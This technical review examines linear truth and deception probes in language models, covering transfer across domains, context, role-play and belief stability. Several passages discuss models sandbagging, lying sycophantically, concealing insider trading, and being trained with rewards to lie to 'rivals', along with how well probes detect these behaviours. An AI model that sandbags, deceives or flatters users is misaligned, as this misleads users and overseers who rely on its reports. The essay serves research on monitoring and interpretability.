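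The choice of layer adds to the problem. For each model, Bao and colleagues used the layer that best separated true from false statements, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. According to Poulis and colleagues, the two components are about equally strong at that layer, so transfer should be unreliable. The same model might well have passed the test on more topics a few layers later. Choosing the layer with the greatest separation is a reasonable way to find information about truth, but it doesn't find the layer where that information is most general.

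The evidence that the model itself causes the failure is stronger for Llama-2-7B. At the layers where the other models separated true from false statements well, Llama-2-7B did so clearly only for Spanish translations. When Marks and Tegmark plotted its activations for number comparisons, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The model may have no general truth direction, or only a very weak one.

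For the other models, the failure requires both a strong polarity-sensitive component at the probed layer and a probe whose training sentences lead it to confuse the two components, so it is misleading to blame only the model or only the probe. Training the probe on balanced data prevents the failure even when the polarity-sensitive component is strong, and if that component is weak, a badly trained probe can still transfer.

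### Failures without negation

Failures on negated sentences are unusually easy to diagnose because one word reverses the truth label and researchers know which sentences contain it. A failure to generalize between trivia and mathematics is harder to diagnose because no obvious variable changes sign between the two.

The algebra also changes if each task has its own local cue, as in the invented model with t, f and g. There, the first domain's probe, (1, 2, 0), gives a true item a score of 5 in its own domain and 1 in the other. The ranking would not reverse, but noise could easily hide such a weak signal. If the tasks shared nothing, the transferred probe would perform at chance. An AUROC slightly above 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret, whereas one near 0 suggests that the probe has picked up something that changes sign.

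Many of the failures between tasks are of the weak kind, which the two-direction account does not explain. The clearest example is the two-city probe of Poulis and colleagues, which transferred poorly to five-city statements. None of these statements contains "not", and Poulis and colleagues read the activations at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, well after the general direction had overtaken the polarity-sensitive one.

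## Does training on many domains find one shared direction or add up separate ones?

One possible explanation for weak transfer between tasks is that each task's own cues mask a signal they all share. If so, training one probe on many domains should help, because averaging across domains shrinks the cues that work in only one of them but leaves the shared signal at full strength. Joint training does produce probes that work in all their training domains, but a probe could also do this by adding up unrelated signals, one for each domain.

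### Two models that pass the same test

Two invented models show the difference. In both, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

In the separate model, each domain has its own axis. The activation in domain k is √5·t·e_k, where e_k is a unit vector perpendicular to the other domains' axes. In the shared model, the activation is t(s + 2e_k), where s is an axis common to all domains. The factor √5 makes the truth signal equally strong in both models. Each coordinate of an activation also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

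Suppose we fit a difference-of-means probe to equal numbers of statements from n domains. In the separate model, the probe points along e₁ + … + e_n. In the shared model, it points along

w = s + (2/n)(e₁ + … + e_n).

If the true statements in a test domain have the average activation m and the false ones have −m, the probe's score there is

AUROC = Φ(√2 · w·m / ‖w‖),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In a new domain of the shared model, w·m is 1 and ‖w‖² is 1 + 4/n.

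| Number of training domains | Separate model, training domains | Separate model, new domain | Shared model, training domains | Shared model, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The joint probe works in its training domains in both models. With ten domains it does worse in the separate model, but doubling the strength of the separate signals would raise its score from 0.84 to 0.98. Researchers don't know how strong the signals are in a real model, and specialised probes often score too close to 1 for researchers to estimate the strength well from those scores. We therefore can't tell which kind of model we have from the joint probe's success in its training domains.

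Testing on a new domain can distinguish a shared direction from separate ones. As we add training domains, AUROC on the new domain stays at 0.50 in the model with separate directions but rises towards 0.92 in the model with a shared direction.

The sum of Azizian and colleagues' seven specialised probes, which worked well on all seven tasks, could have done so in either model.

A probe trained on many domains can succeed in a new one without having found a direction common to all of them. The new domain's truth signal may happen to lie along the direction of just one training domain. Adding training domains makes such a match more likely, so scores in new domains could rise without any universal signal. The most informative test uses a domain unlike any of the training domains.

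### Tests on tasks left out of training

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on a large scale, using 49 datasets that covered 17 types of task, including trivia, arithmetic, news summaries and the sentiment of reviews. Each item contained an answer, which the probe had to classify as right or wrong. The model did not write the answers, so the test concerned the truth of its input.

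They first trained probes for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone. Logistic regression was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged only 54% on eight datasets from other tasks, ranging from 46.5% to 62%. A difference-of-means probe averaged 51% on those eight datasets.

They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from the three remaining types: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Average accuracy was 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The shared model predicts this pattern, because more examples from one domain don't remove that domain's local cue.

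Two features of the data could have made the test too easy. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for four of the eight test datasets and for some of the training datasets, so a probe might have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing. The training data also included versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with longer answers. Neither seems to explain the result. The difference-of-means probe averaged about 72% both on the four test datasets that came with their own wrong answers and on the six other than Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

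The joint probe still missed some information. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 69% to 79%. The probe trained without these tasks therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that was possible with them.

Liu and colleagues' probe also combined the outputs of several attention heads, which are the parts of the attention mechanism in each layer. For each training dataset, they picked the one or two heads that best predicted correctness, then joined the outputs of all the chosen heads into one long vector. This is one decoding scheme, fixed before testing on the new tasks, but it isn't one direction at one layer. Probes that read ordinary layer activations did at least three points worse.

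In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with five datasets of questions and factual claims. Probes trained on one dataset had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others. Training on all the datasets except the test one raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Scores as low as 0.39 suggest that some local cues reverse between datasets. For instance, a probe trained on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions might learn to treat familiar claims as false.

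Restricting a probe to fewer directions can also remove local cues, without adding training domains. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on role-played deception, then tested it on other kinds, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and reports that conceal insider trading. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.61 on sandbagging and 0.71 on the insider trading reports. They then restricted the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the best 8 to 15 of the first 100 components, its AUROC rose to about 0.83 on sandbagging and 0.93 on the insider trading reports.

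However, they chose those components using labelled examples from the test domain, which could work even if the domains share nothing. A component irrelevant to role-play still gets a small weight with a roughly random sign. About half of these components will have the right sign for sandbagging by chance, and the search can keep those.

A second experiment avoids this problem. For each component, a language model read example training texts from both ends and rated how well the contrast between them would generalize, without seeing any test data. With the 19 highest-rated components, AUROC was 0.88 on the insider trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. This is good evidence that role-play and the insider trading reports share a signal, but weak evidence that sandbagging shares it too.

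Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue against looking for a universal detector of deception. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a prompt had told the model to be honest or dishonest, varied the wording of the prompts, and tested the probes on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.69 for a standard probe, 0.72 for the best single probe for all datasets, and 0.80 when they chose the best probe for each dataset.

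This comparison favours the specialised probes, because Natarajan and colleagues chose them using the test results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by chance. They also chose the all-purpose probe from a set that each came from one pair of prompts, instead of training one probe on several kinds of deception together. They cut off the last five tokens of each training response so that the probes would detect an intention to deceive rather than the truth of the statement. A model could have many kinds of deceptive intention and still represent truth in one way.

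### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

To find out how general truth directions are, Ying and colleagues built a collection of statements covering five kinds of truth.

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
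| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. (An action generally recognised as ethical.) |

They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they compared the model's plain answers to science and mathematics questions with its answers after reading an expert user's biography and opinion. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Llama-3.3-70B, their main model, switched in 8.5% of cases. The honest comparison cases used the same question and biography, but the user's answer matched the model's original one.

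In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies. It is debatable whether these labels measure what the model believes. They also tested the probes on existing examples of role-played lies, insider trading and sandbagging.

Probes trained and tested on the same domain had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. In the other direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored only about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

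They then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. They infer that the earlier failures came from "incomplete recovery of general direction, not its absence".

The joint probe's result doesn't show that it found one shared direction. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits each dataset into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. The probe was therefore tested on new statements from domains it had trained on, and it could have passed by adding up separate directions for those domains. A better test would be to train on everything except sycophantic lies and then test on those.

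The transfer between the five kinds of truth is much stronger evidence, because the probe was tested on a domain it hadn't been trained on. If the axes were wholly separate, those scores would have been near 0.5. The scores may be slightly too high, since Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best among these statements. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the statements, so the wording of true and false statements may differ in similar ways across domains. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicts truth little better than chance in most of the older datasets it checked, and the same check would be useful here.

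Calling the joint probe's direction a general truth direction is also misleading. The probe ranks true statements above false ones when the statements are plain, but in the expectation-inverted set it has to rank false ones above true ones to match the labels. A probe that tracked literal truth the same way everywhere would have an AUROC near 0 on that set, so the joint direction must track something else, perhaps whether a statement fits what the user asked for. It resembles the polarity-sensitive direction for negated sentences, except that the context, rather than the word "not", reverses the sign.

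The table compares the main tests of joint training.

| Study | Was the test domain new to the probe? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, a different type of task | About 70% accuracy, against 51–54% with TruthfulQA alone |
| Cho and colleagues | Yes, a different dataset | AUROC of 0.73–0.91, against 0.39–0.66 with one dataset |
| Azizian and colleagues, six tasks | Yes, the seventh task | Clearly worse than a probe made for that task |
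| Azizian and colleagues, seven tasks | No | Close to the specialised probes |
| Ying and colleagues, all domains | No | About as good as the best individual probes |

The studies with new domains suggest that models share some information about truth across many tasks. They don't show that this shared information is strong enough to replace specialised probes, or that it extends to every kind of lie.

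### Are the directions as different as they look?

Azizian and colleagues had treated low cosine similarity between probes as evidence of separate encodings. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, even for definitional and empirical statements, where transfer was nearly perfect. They propose a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

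cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)],

where w_A is the probe from the training domain, w_B is the probe from the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The matrix gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot.

For example, let w_A = (1, 2) and w_B = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.6, so they appear to point in largely opposite directions. Now suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The new measure is then

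(100 − 4) / (100 + 4) = 0.92.

The probes give the second number different weights, but it varies so little that their scores hardly differ. This matters in real models because their activations vary mostly in a few directions. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B contain 8,192 numbers but vary substantially in fewer than 200 directions on these data.

The new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues say that geometry therefore explains the pattern of transfer, but the measure is closer to a restatement of the transfer results than an explanation of them. Its formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. The second probe was made for those statements and classifies them almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do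 well.

Two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still classify almost every statement the same way, which is a further reason to distrust the ordinary cosine.

### Removing the directions one by one

Ying and colleagues' main claim is that general and specific truth directions coexist in the same model, along with directions that work in some domains but not others. To look for them, they trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction w from every activation:

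h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w.

They then trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four, each at right angles to the others, also worked in every domain.

After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of domains, about 20 in total, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the rest.

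A probe can use each of these directions, but we can't infer from their number how many truth variables the model has. Suppose a model has a single truth variable, so that the average true and false activations differ only by the vector (1, 0). Logistic regression may choose w = (1, −1) to cancel noise that affects both coordinates. Removing the component along w from the difference leaves (0.5, 0.5), so a second probe can still separate true from false. The second probe's direction is at right angles to the first, even though both probes detect the same variable. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is not an ideal way to erase a concept.

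The specific directions may not represent truth either. A direction that works only for fiction might, for example, detect how often a character's name appears near some other word. It would still count as a truth direction for Ying and colleagues, who define these directions by what they encode and not by how the model uses them. Their results therefore also fit the hypothesis Marks and Tegmark favoured, that a model has one shared truth variable and many local features that correlate with truth.

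In another experiment, they erased all linearly readable information about truth in one domain. Probes for that domain fell to chance, but new probes for the other domains still worked perfectly in their own domains. This rules out the simplest version of a single truth direction, in which one direction carries everything the model represents about truth, because erasing it for one domain would have made probes for the others fail too.

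The erasure doesn't rule out a shared component. In the shared model, erasing the direction s + 2e_k for one domain leaves most of s intact, so transfer between two other domains falls only from 0.74 to 0.70. In the real model, some probes still transferred well to certain domains but failed completely on others. The shared model doesn't predict these failures, so they suggest that some domains share more with each other than with the rest.

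Ying and colleagues also estimate how much each group of domains shares. Their estimates are largest for groups of three to six domains, and they conclude that truth directions form a patchwork. However, the calculation assumes that erasing truth in one domain also removes every direction that domain shares with others, which is false in the shared model. Transfer would survive the erasure, and the calculation would attribute it to groups that exclude the erased domain, even though every domain shares s. The selective failures are better evidence for a patchwork than these estimates are.

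### Chat training and sycophancy

Sycophancy was less distinct from the other domains before chat training. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several models. Probes trained on the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

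In the invented shared model, a probe trained on one domain scores 0.74 on a new one. If the shared component is half as strong in the new domain, the score falls to 0.62. The observed drop could likewise come from a shared signal that weakened in sycophantic contexts but didn't disappear. The drops match only because of the strengths chosen for the model, but the example shows that a large loss of transfer doesn't require a separate representation.

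Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the causation could also go the other way. Training that rewards agreement might change how the model responds when a user states an opinion, which would then change the activations. Either way, a probe that works on a base model may work much less well after chat training.

### Does the model use the general direction?

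A direction that separates true from false in every domain still needs to affect the model's output before we can call it a belief. Ying and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

They then pushed the model's activations along a truth direction. Directions specific to one domain increased the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and lowering it by about 7%.

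One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the real model would resemble the separate model. The general direction would be useful for monitoring, but it would fail the use criterion for belief because the model wouldn't rely on it.

But the test may have favoured the specific directions. Many of them came from datasets about facts, and the test used factual questions. The general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. A fairer comparison would use a general direction fitted without sycophancy, or test all the directions on several kinds of task.

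The measure also has a problem. If a direction marks whatever the model is processing as true, pushing along it should make both answers seem true and so raise the probability of both. The wrong answer should gain more, because the model already treats the correct one as true. Pushing along the general direction had both effects, so the result is compatible with a general truth signal that the model uses. Changing the model's reading of one particular claim, as in the umbrella example, would be a better test of belief.

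Other experiments show larger effects, but with less general directions. Cho and colleagues changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points by shifting its activations along a correctness direction. That direction came from TruthfulQA, and directions from a single dataset transfer poorly. Liu and colleagues retrained LLaMA2-7b-chat to judge whether answers were correct, without altering activations directly. Their original probes, without refitting, then scored 74–75% on the retrained model, up from 69–70% before. This suggests that learning to judge answers strengthened the signal the probes already detected, but it doesn't show that the model's judgements depend on that signal.

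Mendozza and Søgaard used linear probes on layer activations and on single attention heads, and they report a more favourable result on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

| Criterion | Mendozza and Søgaard's finding |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changes behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data gives directions that are consistent across domains |

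They find the single-head results particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalist accounts identify mental states by the role they play in a system, whatever the system is made of.

The finding about single heads matters because a head has less room for separate signals than a whole layer. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, a head outputs 128 numbers, while a layer activation has 4,096. If one head carries truth across many domains, a shared signal is more likely, although 128 numbers could still hold a separate axis for each of a few dozen domains. As with Ying and colleagues' joint probe, consistency across domains would be stronger evidence of a shared signal if it extended to domains outside the training data.

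A single state also has to meet all four criteria. Ying and colleagues' general direction worked in every training domain but did not improve the model's answers, while their specific directions slightly improved its answers but did not work across domains.

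## When context changes a probe's reading, has the belief changed?

Most of the tests so far compared different statements, but researchers can also keep the statement the same and change the text around it. The results can be interpreted using an everyday rule that a belief should change when the evidence does, but not when only the role, the instruction or the audience changes. For example, an actor who plays a flat-earther doesn't become unsure about the shape of the earth.

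The table applies this rule to belief and to two states that are easy to mistake for it. One is acceptance, like a defence lawyer's working assumption that a client is innocent. The other is the answer the context calls for, whether or not it is true.

| What changes | Belief | Acceptance | Answer the context calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Moves | Usually moves | Usually moves |
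| Irrelevant text | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| An instruction to answer falsely | Stays | Stays | Reverses |
| A character to play | Stays | May change | Changes |
| The cost of being wrong | Stays | May change | May change |

The rule describes a reasonable believer, which a model may not be. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases under persuasion with relevant information, and in 65.7% under appeals to empathy. So a probe reading that changes without new evidence could still reflect a change in belief made for a bad reason. In that case, we would expect the change to outlast the role or instruction that caused it, and the model to reason from the new belief.

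How researchers measure the change also matters. They can freeze a probe and apply it in the new context to see whether its reading changes, or they can fit a new probe there and compare the two probes' directions. The directions can differ even if the model classifies every statement the same way in both contexts.

### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to evidence. They gave a model a premise followed by a hypothesis, and probed the hypothesis. Some prompts used school science questions, such as which month has the shortest period of daylight in New York. The premise that December falls in New York's winter supports the answer "December" and counts against "June".

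On these questions, a Llama2-7b probe trained without premises gave the hypotheses an average probability of 0.50. When the prompt included the premises, the probe gave 0.78 to hypotheses the premises supported and 0.24 to those they contradicted, which is how a belief should respond.

But irrelevant text moved the readings too. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or with unrelated premises, and compared the size of the two effects:

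|p(hypothesis after irrelevant text) − p(hypothesis alone)| / |p(hypothesis after premise) − p(hypothesis alone)|.

The ratio of the shift caused by noise to the shift caused by evidence averaged 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, after trimming extreme values. Noise therefore moved the probe's reading about as far as evidence did, but the ratio ignores direction, and only evidence had to move the reading in the right direction. A probe trained with premises present had ratios of 0.52 and 0.58, so much of the oversensitivity came from the probe's training.

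They also tried prompts that called the premises incorrect. Since the premises are true, a model relying on its own knowledge would ignore this, while one that went along with the prompt would not. For supported hypotheses, the average reading was 0.78 when the prompt called the premise correct, 0.59 when it called the premise incorrect, and 0.50 without a premise. Llama2-7b thus seemed to rely partly on its own knowledge and partly on the prompt. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the readings in later layers more sensitive to what the prompt asserted. This could be acceptance, with the model adopting whatever the conversation stipulates, or it could be belief, because being told something is usually some evidence for it.

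In a last experiment, on Llama2-13b, they altered the premise's activations. Pushing a premise towards false lowered the probe's reading of hypotheses it supported by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the reading of those it contradicted. The truth reading of one sentence therefore affects that of another, as it would if the model were drawing inferences from its beliefs. However, they measured this effect with a probe and not in the model's answers.

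### Directions that turn with the prompt

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far added context turns a truth direction. They instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to write a text supporting a statement and, separately, one refuting it. For each statement, they took the activations just before the model began to write, and defined the truth vector as

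v = a(true text) − a(false text).

The true text is the one that supports a true statement or refutes a false one. They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt.

The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, then levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with what it had learned. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradicting passage turned the vector 13 degrees more than a passage about some other statement, while an agreeing passage turned it 10 degrees less.

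The truth labels cancel out of this calculation, so the apparent sensitivity to evidence may not reflect a change in belief. Let d = a(supporting text) − a(refuting text). Then v = d for a true statement and v = −d for a false one. The statement has the same label with and without the passage, so v is either d in both cases or −d in both cases, and the angle between the two values of v equals the angle between the two values of d. That angle would be the same if every label in the dataset were wrong. The experiment therefore measures how context changes the model's preparation to support or refute a claim. A contradicting passage plausibly changes that preparation a good deal, whether or not it changes what the model takes to be true.

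An instruction to judge a statement contains no evidence about whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for bare statements with probes for the same statements in a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the two probes' directions in Llama-3.1-8B were almost perpendicular, but the directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

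That alone is weak evidence of a different representation, as Ying and colleagues' nearly perpendicular probes showed. It is more informative to apply the probes trained on bare statements to the instructed prompts without retraining them. When Poulis and colleagues did this, performance dropped sharply at some layers on plain and negated city statements. It dropped a lot throughout on the counting tasks, and got worse on arithmetic but did not collapse.

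The instructions also improved transfer between subjects. At layer 25, the AUROC of a probe trained on one-step arithmetic and tested on city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.00. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic, which had transferred only weakly, reached 0.96. Perhaps the question makes the model compute whether a statement on any subject is correct and store the result in a common form. But the probes were applied at the last position, just before the answer is due, so they might instead detect an upcoming "yes" or "no", which would be the same for arithmetic and geography. Poulis and colleagues ruled out the colon as the cause by replacing it with a full stop, but the model was still about to answer.

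Reading the activation at the end of the statement, before the word "Answer", would help distinguish these explanations. The instruction comes first in the prompt, so it could already have affected that activation.

### When the training data cannot single out truth

Jayabahu treats context effects as an identification problem, meaning that the data fit two interpretations equally well, however much of the data one collects. In the game of allies and rivals, let y be the true value of the secret bit, a the answer the game prescribes, and r the audience, with r = 0 for an ally and r = 1 for a rival. Then

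a = y if r = 0, and a = 1 − y if r = 1.

In ally conversations, the truth label y always equals the prescribed answer a, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on them are the same probe. More ally conversations or a better training method would not distinguish the two.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score alone does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe could not have succeeded by adding up signals for the prescribed answer and the audience, since no weighted sum of the two gives the true bit in all four combinations.

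A probe trained on ally conversations sometimes tracks the truth instead of the prescribed answer. In most of the models whose probes reversed at the last layer, the same kind of probe read the true bit perfectly at an earlier layer. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the true bit.

Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows why comparing newly fitted probes can mislead. Jayabahu used fourteen prompts to instruct Llama-3.1-8B, in different ways, to deceive rivals. When a new probe was trained on ally conversations for each prompt, the AUROC in rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one frozen probe from a reference prompt, it ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one prompt, both probes classified ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored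 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Fitting could also explain some of the change that Poulis and colleagues found between the directions for different prompts.

Freezing a probe is not always safer than training a new one. Jayabahu also built a version of the game in which the model has to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. On this version, a probe trained on the original game fell to 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000.

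The probe that scored 1.000 in the main experiment may have been reading a copy of the input, because the prompt stated the bit. The version with queues makes simple copying less likely as a general explanation, because the inferred bit was unreadable up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But no model in that version lied to rivals reliably, so Jayabahu could not repeat the main result there. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival conversations, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may not have labelled conversations of this kind.

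The result also doesn't show that the model used the bit the probe recovered. Pushing the model's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a version of Gemma that lied because of an instruction, the direction that tracked the truth less accurately had more influence on the answers. Jayabahu applied the same push in every conversation, so the test cannot distinguish a change in what the model takes the bit to be from a general bias towards one answer. The recovered bit meets the accuracy criterion for belief, but there is little evidence that it meets the use criterion.

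### Playing a character

A probe can also fail to separate truth from what a character would say. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Gemma 3 27B on correct and incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored incorrect answers above correct ones.

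To remove this effect, they trained new probes on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, using the factual answers as labels both times. These probes still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model's character describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the probe scored false claims about chakras above true ones, while its readings of basic science facts barely changed. The model's own answers followed the same pattern, as its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero but it still got 95% of the general questions right.

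Lampinen and colleagues' new probes may also have tracked what the speaker believes rather than what is true. The probes were trained on both normal conversation and opposite day. Someone playing opposite day says the reverse of the truth but still believes the correct answer, so truth and the speaker's belief match throughout the training data. In the chakra conversation, the character believes false things about chakras. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would reverse on those claims and still classify science facts correctly.

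This would also explain why the readings swung back and forth with the speaker when the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious. A state that reverses at every turn, with no new evidence, is unlikely to be a belief, and Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the changes as role-play. The readings moved much less after the model had told a science fiction story, where the pretence was explicit. The researchers could not test whether the state they measured influenced the model's answers, because they took the readings after the answer was already in the text.

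*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports much smaller shifts. The study had Llama 3.3 70B role-play 15 historical figures. It compared probe readings on false statements the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with readings on false statements about the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Because both kinds of statement are false, the comparison isolates the effect of the character's view.

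Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the score of falsehoods its characters believe by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The model played its characters convincingly but usually gave up these claims when a user challenged them. The table compares this fine-tuning with two deeper kinds of training. Open character training teaches a model a character's outlook through written principles and self-descriptions. Emergent misalignment is a broad change for the worse that follows training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

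| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different statements, and its probe score covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, emergent misalignment looks more like a change of belief than role-play does. The probe readings, the model's defence of the claims and its reasoning changed together, even though the model had received no evidence for the claims. The study fitted a new probe to each retrained model, but that doesn't explain the shifts for emergent misalignment, because the original probe showed equal or larger ones.

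The study also trained a probe to separate statements the characters would have believed from those they would have rejected. This probe's cosine similarity with the truth probe was −0.003, which the study takes as evidence that the truth probe was not simply detecting the characters' opinions. As with the instructions, a low cosine similarity isn't enough to show this. Correlating the two probes' scores on the same statements would be a better check.

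The two studies of role-play may disagree because they set up the roles differently. The historical characters came from short prompts, lists of facts or fine-tuning, whereas in the chakra conversation the model's character had spent several turns asserting the claims in question. The studies also trained their probes differently, Lampinen and colleagues on answers and the historical study on plain statements. Running both probes on both sets of conversations would show how much of the difference comes from the probe.

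### How firmly does the model hold the belief?

A model that believes something should not give it up because of irrelevant text, and several recent measures test this. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used made-up claims such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." In one test, they counted such claims as true and retrained the probe. Up to 32.7% of the true statements that the original probe had classified correctly were then no longer classified as true. They call these losses retractions of belief, but retraining changed only the probe, not the model or its activations.

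Their other test put 100 of the made-up claims in the prompt and asked the model about real statements. The model stopped calling up to 36.3% of those statements true. This effect of context is real but unreasonable, since a fictional city has no bearing on where a real one is. But the test measured the model's answers, which might change before its beliefs do.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, apply an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, for whom a belief has to remain probable given anything else the believer does not reject. They measure the stability of a belief P as

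γ(P) = the share of claims x, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is the lowest probability the probe gives to anything it classifies as a belief. To estimate Pr(P | x), they probe sentences of the form "Given x, P." Across 12 models, the typical average was 0.88 for locations of cities and 0.71 for medical facts.

γ predicts behaviour to some extent. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more than stable ones of similar probability when a user repeatedly challenged them. But γ can also be high because a model ignores good evidence. If x is strong evidence against P, a reasonable believer should stop believing P, and doing so lowers γ. A better test would score relevant and irrelevant claims separately, as Schouten and colleagues did.

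A probe's reading also leaves out how much evidence a belief rests on. If one coin has landed heads in 6 of 10 tosses and another in 600 of 1,000, the estimated chance of heads is 0.6 for both. Ten more heads in a row would raise the first estimate to 0.8 (16/20) but the second only to about 0.604 (610/1,010). *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that models track such differences poorly. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of past results had as much effect as a few dozen observations written out individually, whether it reported 8 results or 64.

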